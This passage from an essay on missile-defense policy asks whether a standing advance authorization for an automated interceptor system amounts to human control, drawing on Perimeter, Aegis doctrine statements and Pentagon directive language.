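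In each of these cases, authority passed to another person, who would still have to judge the particular attack. The Soviet Union kept a person in the decision even in Perimeter, a more extreme system that entered service in the 1980s and was meant to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, authority would pass to officers in a bunker, who would decide whether to launch. Soviet designers had considered a version with no officers and rejected it.

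The Navy's Aegis system is the closest precedent for a machine that applies the conditions of a standing authorization itself. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, crews write "doctrine statements" that specify which threats the ship may engage and how much of the process is automatic. In one mode, the ship fires by itself at anything that meets the conditions. The captain decides when to activate this mode and can use a key to prevent all firing. The Navy has used this arrangement for decades.

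Aegis makes it harder to argue that such an order is unprecedented or inherently reckless. But an Aegis captain writes the order for one ship in a known area, usually for a limited period, and is on board if it goes wrong. A Golden Dome order could cover much of the world's missile fields from a headquarters in Colorado, and a mistake could involve a nuclear power. Eisenhower's delegations could have had consequences on that scale, but they left the judgment to people.

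### Whether advance authorization is human control

Those who answer yes say that people should exercise control when they have time to think, and that the machine adds no purpose of its own. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* says, "At machine speed, governance is whatever was specified before the crisis." It recommends a named authority who can order, override and answer for what the software does. It also recommends keeping records of what the system observed, which options it considered and which version of the software was running. Such records would let investigators determine whether a mistaken shot came from a bad rule or bad data.

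This answer is convincing if the authorization is short and given during a war with North Korea, there are few harmless launches in the area, and satellites can check the authorization's conditions in time. The commander who signed it should still be on duty and able to revoke it. If the system then fires at a North Korean missile, it has done what that commander intended, and the commander can explain why.

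Those who say standing authorization is not human control argue that a commander who can't consider the individual launch controls the policy but not the use of force. Nobody decided to shoot at the particular rocket. The commander approved a description, and a description written in advance will sometimes fit things its author never imagined. If an unannounced satellite launch met every condition, firing would comply with the order, even though the commander would have refused if given a few minutes to think. Under the Pentagon's directive, that would probably count as an "unintended engagement", because the directive defines the term by what commanders and operators meant to target.

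The objection is strongest when the order is broad and permanent. If a previous commander signed an authorization years ago that covers every Russian and Chinese launch site, a particular shot reflects very little of anyone's judgment. The objection is weaker for a narrow order, because the commander can foresee nearly everything that might meet its conditions. One way to test an order would be to show past launches to the officer who signed it and ask, with no time limit, which ones the system should have attacked. The more often the officer disagreed with the software, the less the order would express the officer's judgment.

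A surprise attack is the hardest case for supporters. For interceptors to stop the first missile, the authorization must already be in force on an ordinary day, when almost every rocket is harmless, and it must stay in force for years. It must also cover Russia if the system is to protect against an accidental Russian launch as well as a North Korean attack. Such an order would keep the boost-phase layer ready, but it would lack most of the limits that make advance authorization convincing as human control.
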